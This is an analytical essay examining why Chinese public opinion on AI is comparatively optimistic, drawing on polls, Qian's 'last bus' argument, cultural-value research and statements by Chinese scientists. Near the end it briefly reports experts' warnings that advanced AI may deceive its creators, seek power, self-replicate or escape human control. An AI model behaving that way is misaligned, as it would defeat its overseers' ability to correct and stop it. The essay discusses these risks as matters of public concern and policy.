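China's government presents AI as part of national renewal. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 promises to raise productivity and national power to achieve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", as quoted in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In August 2025 the government followed it with a plan called AI+, which aims to bring AI into more than 70 percent of society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The AI+ plan promises "higher-quality, beautiful lives", according to passages from *The New York Times* reproduced in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026).

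The Lowy article contrasts this sense of mission with a Western habit of treating AI as a risk, but its examples are poorly matched. It compares a Chinese industrial plan with the European Union's AI Act, a law to protect people, and a White House statement about rights. It would be fairer to compare the Chinese plan with Donald Trump's promise that America will win the AI race, and the European law with the Chinese rules that require developers to submit models to regulators before release and watermark their output.

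Official plans are one political cause of these attitudes. Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI* argues that in Silicon Valley the industry gets to describe the future, while in China the state does and the industry helps to carry it out. Bequelin's argument bears more directly on loss of control. Because the Communist Party claims to lead everything, he argues, people expect it to answer for whatever AI does to society, and they see AI as its instrument. If so, they have little reason to worry that nobody will be in charge. They could be quite wrong about what the Party can control, and Bequelin cites no poll showing that they think this way, but his argument is one of the few parts of the developmental explanation that would explain calm about catastrophe itself.

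Public reactions to the official story have been mixed. In 1999 the singer Pu Shu had a hit with "New Boy", which mentions Windows 98 and promises a road ahead without suffering. State media remade it in January 2026 as "New Bot", with robots. According to Qian, the new version flopped, and listeners went back to the original to lament that nobody would be so hopeful again. A student who did fieldwork near the new data centres in Guizhou told ChinaTalk that residents were neither proud nor hostile, and that most said the centres made no difference to people like them. DeepSeek's models, however, did make many people proud, because a Chinese company had matched American ones despite American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

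### State media and censorship

The state also limits criticism of AI, so official enthusiasm has less competition. Crashes involving self-driving cars have attracted wide attention online, and censors have then removed posts about them, according to the Times article. When taxi drivers worried about robotaxis, state media compared them to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. ChinaTalk quotes the comparison from Xinhua, which described a sock knitter attacking a sock-knitting machine. Xinhua later listed reasons for Chinese optimism about AI but did not mention its own efforts to encourage it.

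This cause is political too, and its strength is hard to measure. Bequelin argues that censors try to stop each burst of anger from becoming a lasting memory that people could organise around, rather than trying to remove everything. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan wrote a letter complaining that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". The letter circulated across the country, but robotaxis still became more widespread.

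The censored posts in these accounts were about crashes, and the people state media mocked were afraid for their jobs. Neither is evidence that censors suppress talk of human extinction, which mainland outlets have published in translation. Censorship may still indirectly make people calmer about catastrophe, because a public that had read about many self-driving crashes would probably find it easier to believe that engineers cannot fully control what they build.

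### Qian and the last bus

Qian's essay is the most serious attempt to show that apparent optimism about AI in China is partly fear. She asks why a society with high youth unemployment embraces a technology it expects to take jobs, and traces the answer to the 1990s.

By 1997 the government had decided to keep its strategic state enterprises and let the others merge, restructure or collapse. More than 24 million people lost state jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial north-east. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, which once made all of China's lathes and tower cranes, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work. Laid-off workers also lost their *danwei*, or work unit, which had provided housing, medical care and childcare, and had sometimes found them a spouse. The state set up re-employment centres and allowances, but the money was often too little or never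 arrived, and one official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. Two decades later, according to Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai, many young people in the north-east still struggled to find work near home.

The same reforms made other people rich. The economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Such quick success made it easy to believe that those who failed were lazy or incompetent. Officials encouraged this belief by presenting the changes as inevitable and telling people to seize their opportunities. A leading state newspaper wrote in 2019 that when the era discards you, "it will not even say goodbye".

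Qian takes her central idea from the anthropologist Xiang Biao, who described a "last bus" mentality, the fear that the present chance to get ahead is the only one and that missing it means missing everything. According to Qian, new chances have kept coming. Around 2000 it was English, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases. In the late 2010s it was computer programming. In 2023 it was AI, and more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses. In 2026 it was the AI agent OpenClaw.

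Qian accepts that many Chinese people, especially those who did well out of the 1990s, are sincerely enthusiastic about AI. But they may also think they have no choice if they don't want to be left behind. She compares AI with mobile payment, which is convenient, but people without it can't buy things in many shops. People can call a technology "beneficial" for either reason. Qian points out that people called learning English beneficial even when they had little practical use for it.

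Respondents may also be judging whether AI is good for the nation rather than for themselves. An economist whom Qian quotes compared the layoffs to major surgery that the patient could not have survived without. Someone who thinks of AI in this way could tell a pollster that it is beneficial while expecting to lose their own job. Qian concludes that the polls, as written, do not distinguish between these attitudes.

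### How well the evidence supports her

Qian is right that a poll question about benefits and drawbacks does not distinguish people who are delighted from people who are resigned, and few of those who quote it seem to have noticed. Xiang describes a similar gap between answers and feelings in *You've Got to Rely on Yourself . . . and the State!* He notes that polls find high public acceptance of the government, while laid-off workers and others are visibly frustrated and angry, though also hopeful.

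Qian's argument is weaker when applied to other poll questions. Most Chinese respondents also told Ipsos that AI makes them excited. People can be excited about something they feel obliged to do, but "excited" is an odd word for resignation. If the polls are too ambiguous to show that people are enthusiastic, they also cannot show that people feel trapped, so Qian has to support that claim with other evidence.

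Much of that evidence comes from Xiang's fieldwork, which had nothing to do with technology. *The would-be migrant* is about people in the north-eastern province of Liaoning who were preparing to take low-skilled jobs abroad. For his research between 2004 and 2007, Xiang interviewed more than 200 people in four countries, including officials and recruiters. One man, Sun Dianjun, sold his house and his wife's food stall to pay for a job in Singapore, where he discovered that the wage would never cover the cost. Xiang concluded that such people were driven more by fear of being left out of the competition for wealth than by any vision of the future. He also found them "both more anxious and more hopeful" than migrants from the south-east, which fits Qian's mixture of fear and enthusiasm.

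But Liaoning was one of the provinces the layoffs hit hardest. Qian writes that the last-bus mentality has since spread across classes and regions, and her evidence is mostly a series of crazes. The 250,000 people who bought AI courses were about one in 5,600 people in China. She admits that Americans also buy AI courses and try every new product, and that observers there call it hype.

(One of her figures is also stronger than its source. She says that Liaoning was laying off nearly 1,700 workers a day, whereas Xiang gives this as the province's *plan* for 1998 to 2000. The real losses were enormous all the same. State enterprises there employed almost seven million people in 1995 and just over three million in 2011.)

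A better test, which Qian does not try, would be to compare the regions in her own history. If memories of the layoffs produce resigned acceptance of AI, people in Shenyang should describe their feelings about it differently from people in Shenzhen, in the delta that prospered. People in the two cities might give the same answer about benefits and drawbacks for opposite reasons, so a pollster would need to ask whether they agree with a statement like "I would rather AI were not spreading, but I have to learn it". More agreement in Shenyang, particularly among families that lost state jobs, would support Qian's explanation. If agreement were the same in both cities, the layoffs could matter only as a story that the whole country had absorbed, and that story would have spread despite official efforts to keep it quiet. Qian herself says that most records of the layoffs have disappeared from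 public view.

Other places also had mass layoffs. Lyu Xinyu, a scholar Qian quotes, compared Tiexi with the American Rust Belt and Germany's Ruhr. If losing an industry teaches people to accept the next technology without complaint, Americans should have learned to accept AI too. Qian would probably reply that Americans believe they can still stop or steer AI, while Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option. This is a good reply, but it makes the cause politics rather than memory, because people who cannot resist have reason to adapt whether or not their parents lost a job in 1998. Chinese workers still cannot form independent unions, and ChinaTalk recounts how an attempt in Shenzhen in 2018 ended in a crackdown and jail.

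Qian's account is therefore most useful as a correction to the polls and as a description of one kind of Chinese AI user. She has not shown how common such users are, or that the layoffs made them this way.

### Worry about work

ChinaTalk's study gives Qian some independent support. Selina Guo, who leads research on technology and society at the consultancy China Policy, told its writers that most people are trapped in a fear of missing out. They expect that if they don't learn OpenClaw, employers will hire someone who has. Guo and ChinaTalk's writers think this sets workers against one another and makes them less likely to act together.

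Chinese polls also show considerable anxiety about jobs. In September 2025 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. Nearly 80 percent were worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger respondents were more anxious about work. In a survey that the People's Daily reported the same year, 71.59 percent of young people were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That item combines two worries, so someone worried only about the scarcity of graduate jobs could have chosen it.

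The anxiety is uneven. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, compared with 47 percent of American workers, so chatbots threaten fewer of them for now. The estimate is rough and draws on several sources, but it offers an economic reason for Chinese calm that does not depend on outlook. Government employees have secure jobs, while the most exposed are young people who studied for years to get an office job. Some of them have been joking about colleague.skill, a program that is supposed to "distill" a co-worker so the company can keep using their skills after they leave.

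A labour-arbitration panel in Beijing in December 2025 and a court in Hangzhou in April 2026 rejected the argument that an employer may dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job more cheaply. The Hangzhou worker checked quality at a financial-technology company. His employer said AI could take over his work and offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, the company fired him, and it had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan. Xu says the Beijing ruling requires companies to retrain or reassign workers before replacing them, which goes further than ChinaTalk's account of the ruling.

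Chinese judges don't set binding precedents as American ones do, but the authorities choose certain rulings as "representative cases" and have state media publicise them. They chose both of these rulings, which shows what officials want employers and workers to hear and suggests that officials had noticed the anxiety. At about the same time, state media moved from stories like the sock knitter's to articles that treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve.

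The government has gone further since ChinaTalk published its study. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" over how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* says no body of this rank had made such a clear request to slow down before. The cabinet has not turned against the technology, since the same guidelines ask universities to expand AI courses "at an exceptional pace". Many of the economists Sinification surveyed fear that displaced workers will spend less, which would push companies to cut costs by replacing more workers.

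None of this is worry about AI catastrophe. ChinaTalk writes that the stakes "feel existential" to people training for desk jobs, but the threat it describes is that their careers might disappear.

### Optimists who want regulation

Many people in China like AI and also want the government to control it. The totals for each view imply that at least 65 percent of the Beijing students held both. Not all of the developmental explanations predict this combination.

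The humiliation narrative poorly explains why the students want AI regulated. People who mainly feared that China would fall behind should be wary of anything that slows Chinese companies, including their own government's rules. They could answer that good rules make the country stronger, but then the narrative is compatible with almost any policy. Rising incomes explain why the students like AI, but not why they want it regulated.

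Qian's account fits the evidence better than one might expect. An office worker who learns OpenClaw only because her colleagues have learned it might prefer that nobody used it. If she alone refused, she would lack a skill her colleagues had, but a rule that bound everyone would relieve her of the pressure to keep up. Resigned people like her should therefore want regulation. They should also find a worldwide pause appealing, but more of the students opposed one than favoured it. Students at Tsinghua and Peking University may be poor subjects for this test, because they have already secured most of the opportunities that other people fear missing.

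The political explanation fits best. The state both promotes and regulates AI, and people who trust it to do both will see no contradiction between liking AI and wanting rules. Xu found that even sceptics tend to leave questions about the future of technology to the Party. But people who simply repeat what the government prefers would give the same answers as people who trust it.

### From products to catastrophe

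Optimism about AI products explains little about attitudes to catastrophe unless the people who like the products are also the ones who think catastrophe unlikely. The published totals from the student survey do not show whether they are. Seventeen percent of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity, and 20 percent did not agree that it will do more good than harm. The students who saw a threat might all belong to that 20 percent, in which case optimism would predict a lack of concern very well, or nearly all of them might be optimists. Corvino and Li could settle this by publishing how the two answers overlap.

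Some evidence suggests that people answer differently when a pollster mentions risk. In the KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its *risks*, while over 85 percent told Ipsos in 2025 that products using AI have more benefits than *drawbacks*. The samples were different, and the American figure was also lower in the KPMG survey, at 35 percent. Still, at least some of the Chinese optimism seems to be about products rather than AI in general.

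In *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't*, a reply to Qian, Old North Whale Review accepts her account of the layoffs but asks why AI in China never sets off a fear deeper than unemployment. Her history leaves this question open, because people who learned in the 1990s that change is unstoppable and may ruin them have no obvious reason to be calm about machines that nobody can stop.

Familiarity with AI and the lack of alarming news about it may explain much of Chinese attitudes to AI. Lavender Au, a writer who has lived in Beijing for eight years, reports in The Guardian that 80 percent of people in China use AI at least once a week, compared with 54 percent in the United States, and that many see it as just another app. She also writes that American executives publicly discuss the odds of an existential disaster, while the head of DeepSeek talks about monopolies on computing power and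 destructive competition. Xu thinks China is a year or so behind America in both the technology and the excitement about it, and that human-level AI does not feel close to most people there.

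## Testing culture by comparing countries and measuring values

If an intellectual heritage keeps people in China calm about AI, it should have some effect in neighbouring societies that share it. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Vietnam are all Confucian-heritage societies. The first three have different governments and newspapers from China's and are much richer. If the heritage matters, people there should worry less about AI than people in equally rich countries without it, while Indians, Nigerians, Indonesians and Malaysians have no particular reason to share Chinese attitudes. If rising incomes matter more, people in fast-growing countries should have similar attitudes, regardless of their philosophical traditions.

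### China and its neighbours

The fullest data come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It surveyed about a thousand adults online in each of 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | Willing to trust AI | Safeguards adequate | Average worry (1–5) | Income per head | Yearly growth per head |
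|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | 68% | 69% | 2.4 | $13,000 | 5% |
| Singapore | 47% | 50% | 52% | 2.9 | $91,000 | 2% |
| South Korea | 49% | 44% | 37% | 3.0 | $36,000 | 2% |
| Japan | 41% | 28% | 23% | 3.1 | $32,000 | 1% |
| India | 55% | 76% | 73% | 2.8 | $2,700 | 5% |
| Nigeria | 74% | 79% | 70% | – | $1,000 | below 0 |
| Brazil | 44% | 55% | 54% | 3.2 | $10,000 | about 0 |
| Poland | 42% | 41% | 47% | – | $25,000 | 4% |
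| United States | 35% | 41% | 29% | 3.0 | $86,000 | 2% |

(Income is output per head in 2024 at market exchange rates. Growth is the average yearly change in real output per head over the previous ten years. Both are rough figures from national accounts. The researchers published average worry for only 17 countries.)

Japanese respondents were much warier of AI than Chinese respondents. Seventy percent were worried about it, compared with 43 percent in China, and only Finns were less willing to trust it. South Koreans and Singaporeans fall between the two, and their average worry is about the same as the Americans'. A defender of the cultural explanation who expected Confucian heritage to make people calm about AI would have been wrong about Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

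The defender has better evidence on benefits and risks. Of the 30 advanced economies in the survey, South Korea and Singapore had the largest shares who thought the benefits outweigh the risks, and Japan came about eleventh. Three countries picked at random from the 30 would rank that high about 1% of the time. When the same team surveyed 13 of those economies in late 2022, Singapore, South Korea and Japan also took three of the top four places on this question, and Israel tied with South Korea.

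So the heritage may make people somewhat more hopeful about AI, but there are other possible explanations. South Korea and Singapore also have more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and people there may be used to machines. The result also depends on the question asked. Ranking the same 30 countries by willingness to trust AI scatters the three neighbours from fourth place to twenty-ninth, so anyone who chooses the question after seeing the answers can make heritage look important or irrelevant.

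Japanese survey results show how much the wording matters. In the 2023 Ipsos poll, only about a quarter of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, one of the lowest shares of any country polled. The Melbourne team counted people as worried if they felt at least "moderately" worried, the midpoint of the scale. In 1995 Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint of a scale more often than North American students did, so the team's Japanese figure may include many people with no strong feelings. The same habit should also raise the Chinese figure, so actual worry in China may be even lower than 43 percent suggests.

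### Enthusiasm without Confucius

Many of the countries most like China in their attitudes have no Confucian heritage. In the Melbourne survey, Nigerians were more positive than the Chinese about AI's benefits and more willing to trust it. In Egypt, 61 percent thought the benefits outweigh the risks and 71 percent were willing to trust AI. The Melbourne team did not survey Indonesia or Malaysia, but Ipsos did. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2025 Ipsos survey, more than 80 percent of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. Indonesia tied with China as one of the countries most excited about AI, and fewer than half of its respondents were nervous. A year earlier, 80 percent of Indonesians said AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83 percent of Chinese respondents.

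These countries are a serious problem for Amanda Rees's suggestion that Western fear of intelligent machines comes from monotheism, because belief in one God has not made people there afraid of losing their special place to a machine. Indonesia has more Muslims than almost any other country, Egypt is overwhelmingly Muslim, and nearly all Nigerians are Muslim or Christian.

When people in Lagos, Cairo, Jakarta and Shanghai give similar answers, it makes sense to look first for something those places have in common, and they don't share the influence of Zhuangzi. A defender of the cultural explanation can reply that people reach the same opinion by different routes, and could be right. Nigerians might like AI because they hope for better hospitals, and Chinese people because they see themselves as one part of nature.

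### Income and growth

They are all in what the International Monetary Fund calls emerging economies, and the division between emerging and advanced economies matches attitudes to AI more closely than Confucian heritage does. On average, half of people in emerging economies thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 57 percent were willing to trust AI. In advanced economies, the figures were 38 and 39 percent. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI does more for people where other services are scarce. For example, an AI system that reads medical scans is more useful in a district without a radiologist. The researchers found that 82 percent of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65 percent in advanced ones.

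But income does not explain why China is so far above the average for emerging economies. Brazil, Mexico and Argentina have roughly China's income per head, and only 42 to 44 percent of people there thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks. China's figure is about 25 points higher, which is most of its 34-point gap with the United States on the same question.

Rapid economic growth does not seem to be enough to make people enthusiastic about new technology. It fits the contrast between Brazil, where output per head has hardly changed in ten years, and China and India, where it grew by about 5 percent a year. But Nigeria's output per head fell over the same period, and Nigerians are the most enthusiastic of all. Poland has grown at about 4 percent a year, and many Poles, like many people in China, remember a much poorer country, yet they were barely more positive than the Japanese.

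Perhaps people care about the growth they expect rather than the growth they have had. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries most excited about AI tended to be those where most people thought it would benefit the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. This fits the developmental explanation but is a weak test of it. People who already like AI will probably also say it is good for the economy, so the two answers may reflect a single attitude.

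### Confidence in the safeguards

Trust in AI is far more closely related to confidence in existing safeguards than to heritage, income or growth. The Melbourne team asked people whether current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe. Across all 47 countries, the published averages for this question and for trust in AI have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the four Confucian-heritage societies, China ranks first on both measures, followed by Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

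The link holds between individuals as well as countries. Respondents' confidence in the safeguards correlated with their trust in AI at 0.67, and when Gillespie and colleagues modelled several possible influences on trust together, confidence in institutions had the strongest effect. Ipsos found something similar about governments. In Singapore, 81 percent of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76 percent in Indonesia.

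Defenders of the cultural explanation can say that trust in authority is itself a Confucian inheritance. But in the table, only 37 percent of South Koreans and 23 percent of Japanese thought the safeguards adequate, which suggests that the inheritance either does not produce this kind of trust or is easily outweighed by what governments have done recently. People in China may also know more about what their government has done. Forty-nine percent were aware of some law or policy on AI, the highest share in the survey, compared with 17 percent across all countries.

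The correlation is still too strong to take at face value. People who like AI have a reason to think it is under control, so trust in AI may produce confidence in the safeguards as well as result from it. Some respondents may also agree with almost any statement. In emerging economies, 55 percent said the safeguards were sufficient, and 38 percent said there was too much regulation, nearly twice the share in advanced economies. Both answers could be sincere, but a general tendency to agree would produce the same result. In a country where it is unwise to criticise the government, respondents may also say the safeguards are adequate because that is the safe answer.

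### A gap that opened after 2022

In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Melbourne team had asked people in 17 countries how worried they were about AI. The average was 2.6 on the five-point scale in both China and the United States.

Two years later, the American average had risen to 3.0 and the Chinese average had fallen to 2.4. China was the only one of the 17 countries where the average fell. Different people answered each time, so the small Chinese fall may mean little, but the American rise is harder to dismiss. Any explanation that starts with ancient philosophy has to account for why that philosophy made no difference to average worry in 2022.

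Defenders of the cultural explanation answer that inherited ideas might not show up until people have an event to react to. The release of ChatGPT would be that event, and the heritage would explain why Chinese respondents did not become more worried. But average worry rose by 0.2 in South Korea and by 0.3 in both Japan and Singapore, which share much of that heritage. A difference in what people read about AI between 2022 and 2024 would explain the timing more easily.

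The gap in hope is older. In 2022, China already scored 5.4 and the United States 4.0 on a seven-point question about whether benefits outweigh risks. Sindermann and colleagues found a similar difference between Chinese and German samples that year, so culture is still more likely to explain Chinese hope than Chinese calm.

Concern about particular risks differs much less between countries than enthusiasm does. The researchers listed 13 possible harms, from hacking to environmental damage, and on average 79 percent of people in advanced economies and 78 percent in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned about them. China was the least concerned of the 47 countries, but even there the figure was 67 percent. The list did not include extinction or loss of control.

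National attitudes can also change quickly without a new invention. In the Ipsos poll, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who were excited rose by two. Ancient philosophy, such as that of the *Upanishads*, would not explain a change within a single year.

### Why 47 countries are not 47 tests

The comparison includes only four Confucian-heritage societies, and a different result in one of them would change the conclusion. The Melbourne team surveyed mainland China but not Taiwan or Hong Kong. Those two would be the most useful additions because people there share much with the mainland, but not its government or media. Vietnam would also help because it has a Confucian heritage, a Communist government and fast growth.

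The samples are also unrepresentative in the countries that matter most. Seventy-six percent of the Chinese respondents had a university degree, as did 78 percent of the Nigerians and 87 percent of the Indians. People over 65 made up 10 percent of the Chinese sample, compared with the 17 percent needed to make it representative. The differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but a graduate in Lagos who joins an online research panel may differ from her neighbours in other ways.

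Countries also copy one another. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a table of marriage customs from several hundred societies. Galton pointed out that if one society had borrowed a custom from another, Tylor was counting the same case twice. China, Korea and Japan borrowed from one another for more than a thousand years, and the four Confucian-heritage societies in the survey now trade heavily with each other. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia are neighbours and use many of the same apps. A correlation across 47 countries therefore provides much less information than one across 47 unconnected places would.

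One way to try to avoid these problems is to compare countries on a measured value rather than on their heritage. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on "uncertainty avoidance", meaning how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. This is close to the trait that Bing Song finds in the *Book of Changes*, and her account implies low scores throughout the region. Hofstede gave Singapore 8 and China 30, but South Korea 85 and Japan 92, among the higher scores in his data. The split roughly matches the one in trust in AI, which looks promising for some kind of cultural explanation, but not for one based on a shared classic.

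Uncertainty avoidance explains attitudes in western Europe less well. Sweden (29), Ireland (35) and Britain (35) score about as low as China, yet only 32 to 37 percent of people there think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, fewer than in uncertainty-averse Japan. Hofstede's score for China was also originally an estimate, because his main data came from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, when IBM had no staff on the mainland. Even if countries that are calmer about AI had lower average scores, the calm people within each country might not be the ones who tolerate uncertainty.

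### Values measured in individuals

Psychologists can avoid that last problem by measuring the trait and the attitude in the same person. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), by Xiao Ge and colleagues, came closest to doing this for the ideas that writers attribute to Chinese philosophy. The researchers started from two views of the self. In the independent view, a person is separate from the environment and acts on it. In the interdependent view, people and their surroundings continually influence each other, and the boundary between them matters less. The researchers expected people with the independent view to want control over AI, and people with the interdependent view to want a connection with it.

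Ge and colleagues tested this in two surveys that asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it. They were also more likely to prefer an AI that could influence people and its surroundings, while European Americans leaned towards a tool that follows instructions. Ge and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

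This is better evidence than anything Song offered because it comes from ordinary respondents rather than philosophers. It also concerns control, which people would lose in a catastrophe. Someone who never much wanted to control AI might be less disturbed by the thought of failing to control it.

But the surveys measured what kind of AI people would like. Someone who wants a companionable assistant that can turn the heating down on its own initiative has not thereby agreed to a machine that nobody can switch off. The wish for connection may even depend on safety that people take for granted. Most people feel no need to control their friends, partly because they are confident that their friends won't harm them. And the Beijing students, who presumably shared the cultural background of Ge's Chinese respondents, overwhelmingly wanted their government to regulate AI.

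The African American respondents' answers resembled those of the Chinese respondents in some ways and those of European Americans in others. Ge and colleagues explain this by saying that African Americans draw on both independent and interdependent views of the self. If they are right, an interdependent view can develop without Confucianism, so finding one among Chinese respondents does not show that it came from Confucianism.

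In a slightly earlier and broader review, *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kai Chi Yam and colleagues criticized psychologists studying people's dislike of machines for largely ignoring culture. They proposed that history, religion and exposure might make Asians more accepting of machines than Westerners. Defenders of the cultural explanation usually favor the religious reason, since people in some Asian traditions believe that objects can have spirits. Exposure is hardly a cultural reason, because anyone who is regularly around robots gets used to them. Yam and colleagues offered all three as frameworks for future research and did not test them against one another.

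### What mediation can show

To find out whether a trait explains a difference in attitude between two groups, researchers look for mediation. They check that the groups differ in the trait, that people with more of the trait differ in the attitude even within each group, and that the gap between the groups shrinks when they compare people with the same level of the trait. Suppose the share of people with some fear about AI is 20 percentage points higher among American respondents than among Chinese respondents. If the Chinese respondents score one point lower on a scale of wanting control, and each point on the scale goes with a six-percentage-point difference in that share, the trait accounts for six of the 20 points and something else has to account for the other 14.

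*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025), by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, compared attitudes across cultures in two studies with about 1,660 participants in total. In one, students of East Asian background in Canada expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than students of European background did. In the other, the researchers found a similar difference between adults in China and Japan and adults in the United States. The East Asian participants were more inclined to see human qualities in technology, which was associated with their warmer attitude to chatbots.

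The Canadian study is among the best evidence that something inherited affects how people feel about AI, specifically how much they would like to chat with it. Both groups of students lived under the same government and could read the same news, so censorship in Beijing and state enthusiasm for AI cannot easily explain the difference between them, though some may have grown up in Asia or still followed media from there.

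It is unclear whether a tendency to see minds in objects would raise or lower fear of catastrophe. A person who sees a mind in a chatbot may enjoy its company more, but may also find it easier to believe that it has plans. Japanese folklore, which writers often cite to explain a fondness for robots, includes the *tsukumogami*, household tools that acquire spirits in old age. In one medieval tale, a group of them take revenge on the people who threw them out.

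No published study seems to have linked measurements of cultural outlook to beliefs about AI catastrophe. Ge and colleagues and Folk and colleagues measured outlooks, but not beliefs about extinction or loss of control. Brauner and colleagues asked about losing control of AI, but used nationality as a stand-in for culture. People can like an AI, trust its answers and want to be close to it while still thinking that a later one might end humanity, as many people in California do.

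Researchers could test whether interdependence affects worry about AI catastrophe by comparing regions within China. In 2014 Thomas Talhelm and colleagues reported, from tests on 1,162 Han Chinese students, that people from the rice-growing south think more interdependently than people from the wheat-growing north. They attributed this to rice irrigation, which forces neighbours to cooperate. Some scholars dispute the finding, but if it holds, the two groups differ in interdependence while sharing the same government, censors and school history lessons. If interdependence lowers worry, southerners should rate a permanent loss of control over AI as less likely. A fair test would compare neighbouring counties along the boundary between rice and wheat, because the north-east also had the worst layoffs of the 1990s, which could affect the answers.

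## Warnings from Chinese scientists and officials

Even without a study that measures outlook and fear in the same people, critics of the cultural explanations can point to prominent people in China who say that AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. These include China's most honoured computer scientist and its president. Their warnings refute the claim that Chinese culture makes such a worry unthinkable, but they are much weaker evidence of how many Chinese scientists or officials share it.

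### What the scientists have said

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xi Jinping praised his work in a public letter in June 2024. A few weeks later, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had suddenly found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", he said, either because of the nature of computers or because of malicious people (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). MIRI reports that in June 2025 Yao warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks".

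The 2024 speech is unusually good evidence because Yao gave it in China, in his own words, at a conference the government helps run. Officials evidently didn't mind much, since seven months later he was a leading figure in China's new AI safety association.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, is more guarded when speaking for himself. In May 2024 he and Yao co-wrote with others an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". But in April 2026, on a panel about the existential threat of AI with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. In July, in remarks reproduced by Fudan University, he said researchers everywhere should work on "precisely" the questions about AI that Xi had just raised in Shanghai.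 Xue also chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms that call for harmony between humans and computers. A critic therefore cannot treat his views and the government's as independent evidence.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, has signed several joint warnings. He also took part in Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai on the safety of the most advanced AI, held the day after Yao's speech.

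### Joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang and Zeng Yi both signed it, and Zeng repeated the warning to the Security Council two months later. The statement gives no probability, so a person who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign it.

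Signing the October 2025 open letter that prompted Krikke's essay was a stronger commitment, because the letter called for a ban on superintelligence. News coverage such as *AI scientists, celebrities and global figures demand ban on superintelligence* (2025) focused on Western signatories, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Yao and Zhang also reportedly signed the letter.

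Yao and Zhang also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Scientists from China and the West have met five times through IDAIS and issued a statement each time.

| Meeting | Main point of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate to prevent uncontrolled development of advanced AI |
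| Beijing, 2024 | Nobody should build AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators |
| Venice, 2024 | Developers must demonstrate to their own authorities that their systems will not cross such lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against misaligned AI |
| London, 2026 | States should jointly prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

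Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the Venice proposals and repeats the limits agreed in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the topic of the Shanghai meeting.

The London declaration is mainly about people misusing AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They present this as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI. The change of emphasis may mean only that cyberattacks had become more urgent, but critics who cite the declaration as evidence of Chinese fear of rogue machines should mention the change.

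All these statements also come from a small group. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three, and Xue signed two of those. Zeng, Zhang, Yao and Xue together account for most of the statements by Chinese scientists that critics quote. Repeated warnings from the same four people are no better evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe than one warning from each, and perhaps worse if the number of quotations makes the group look larger.

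### Official language on loss of control

Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI since at least 2023. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments.

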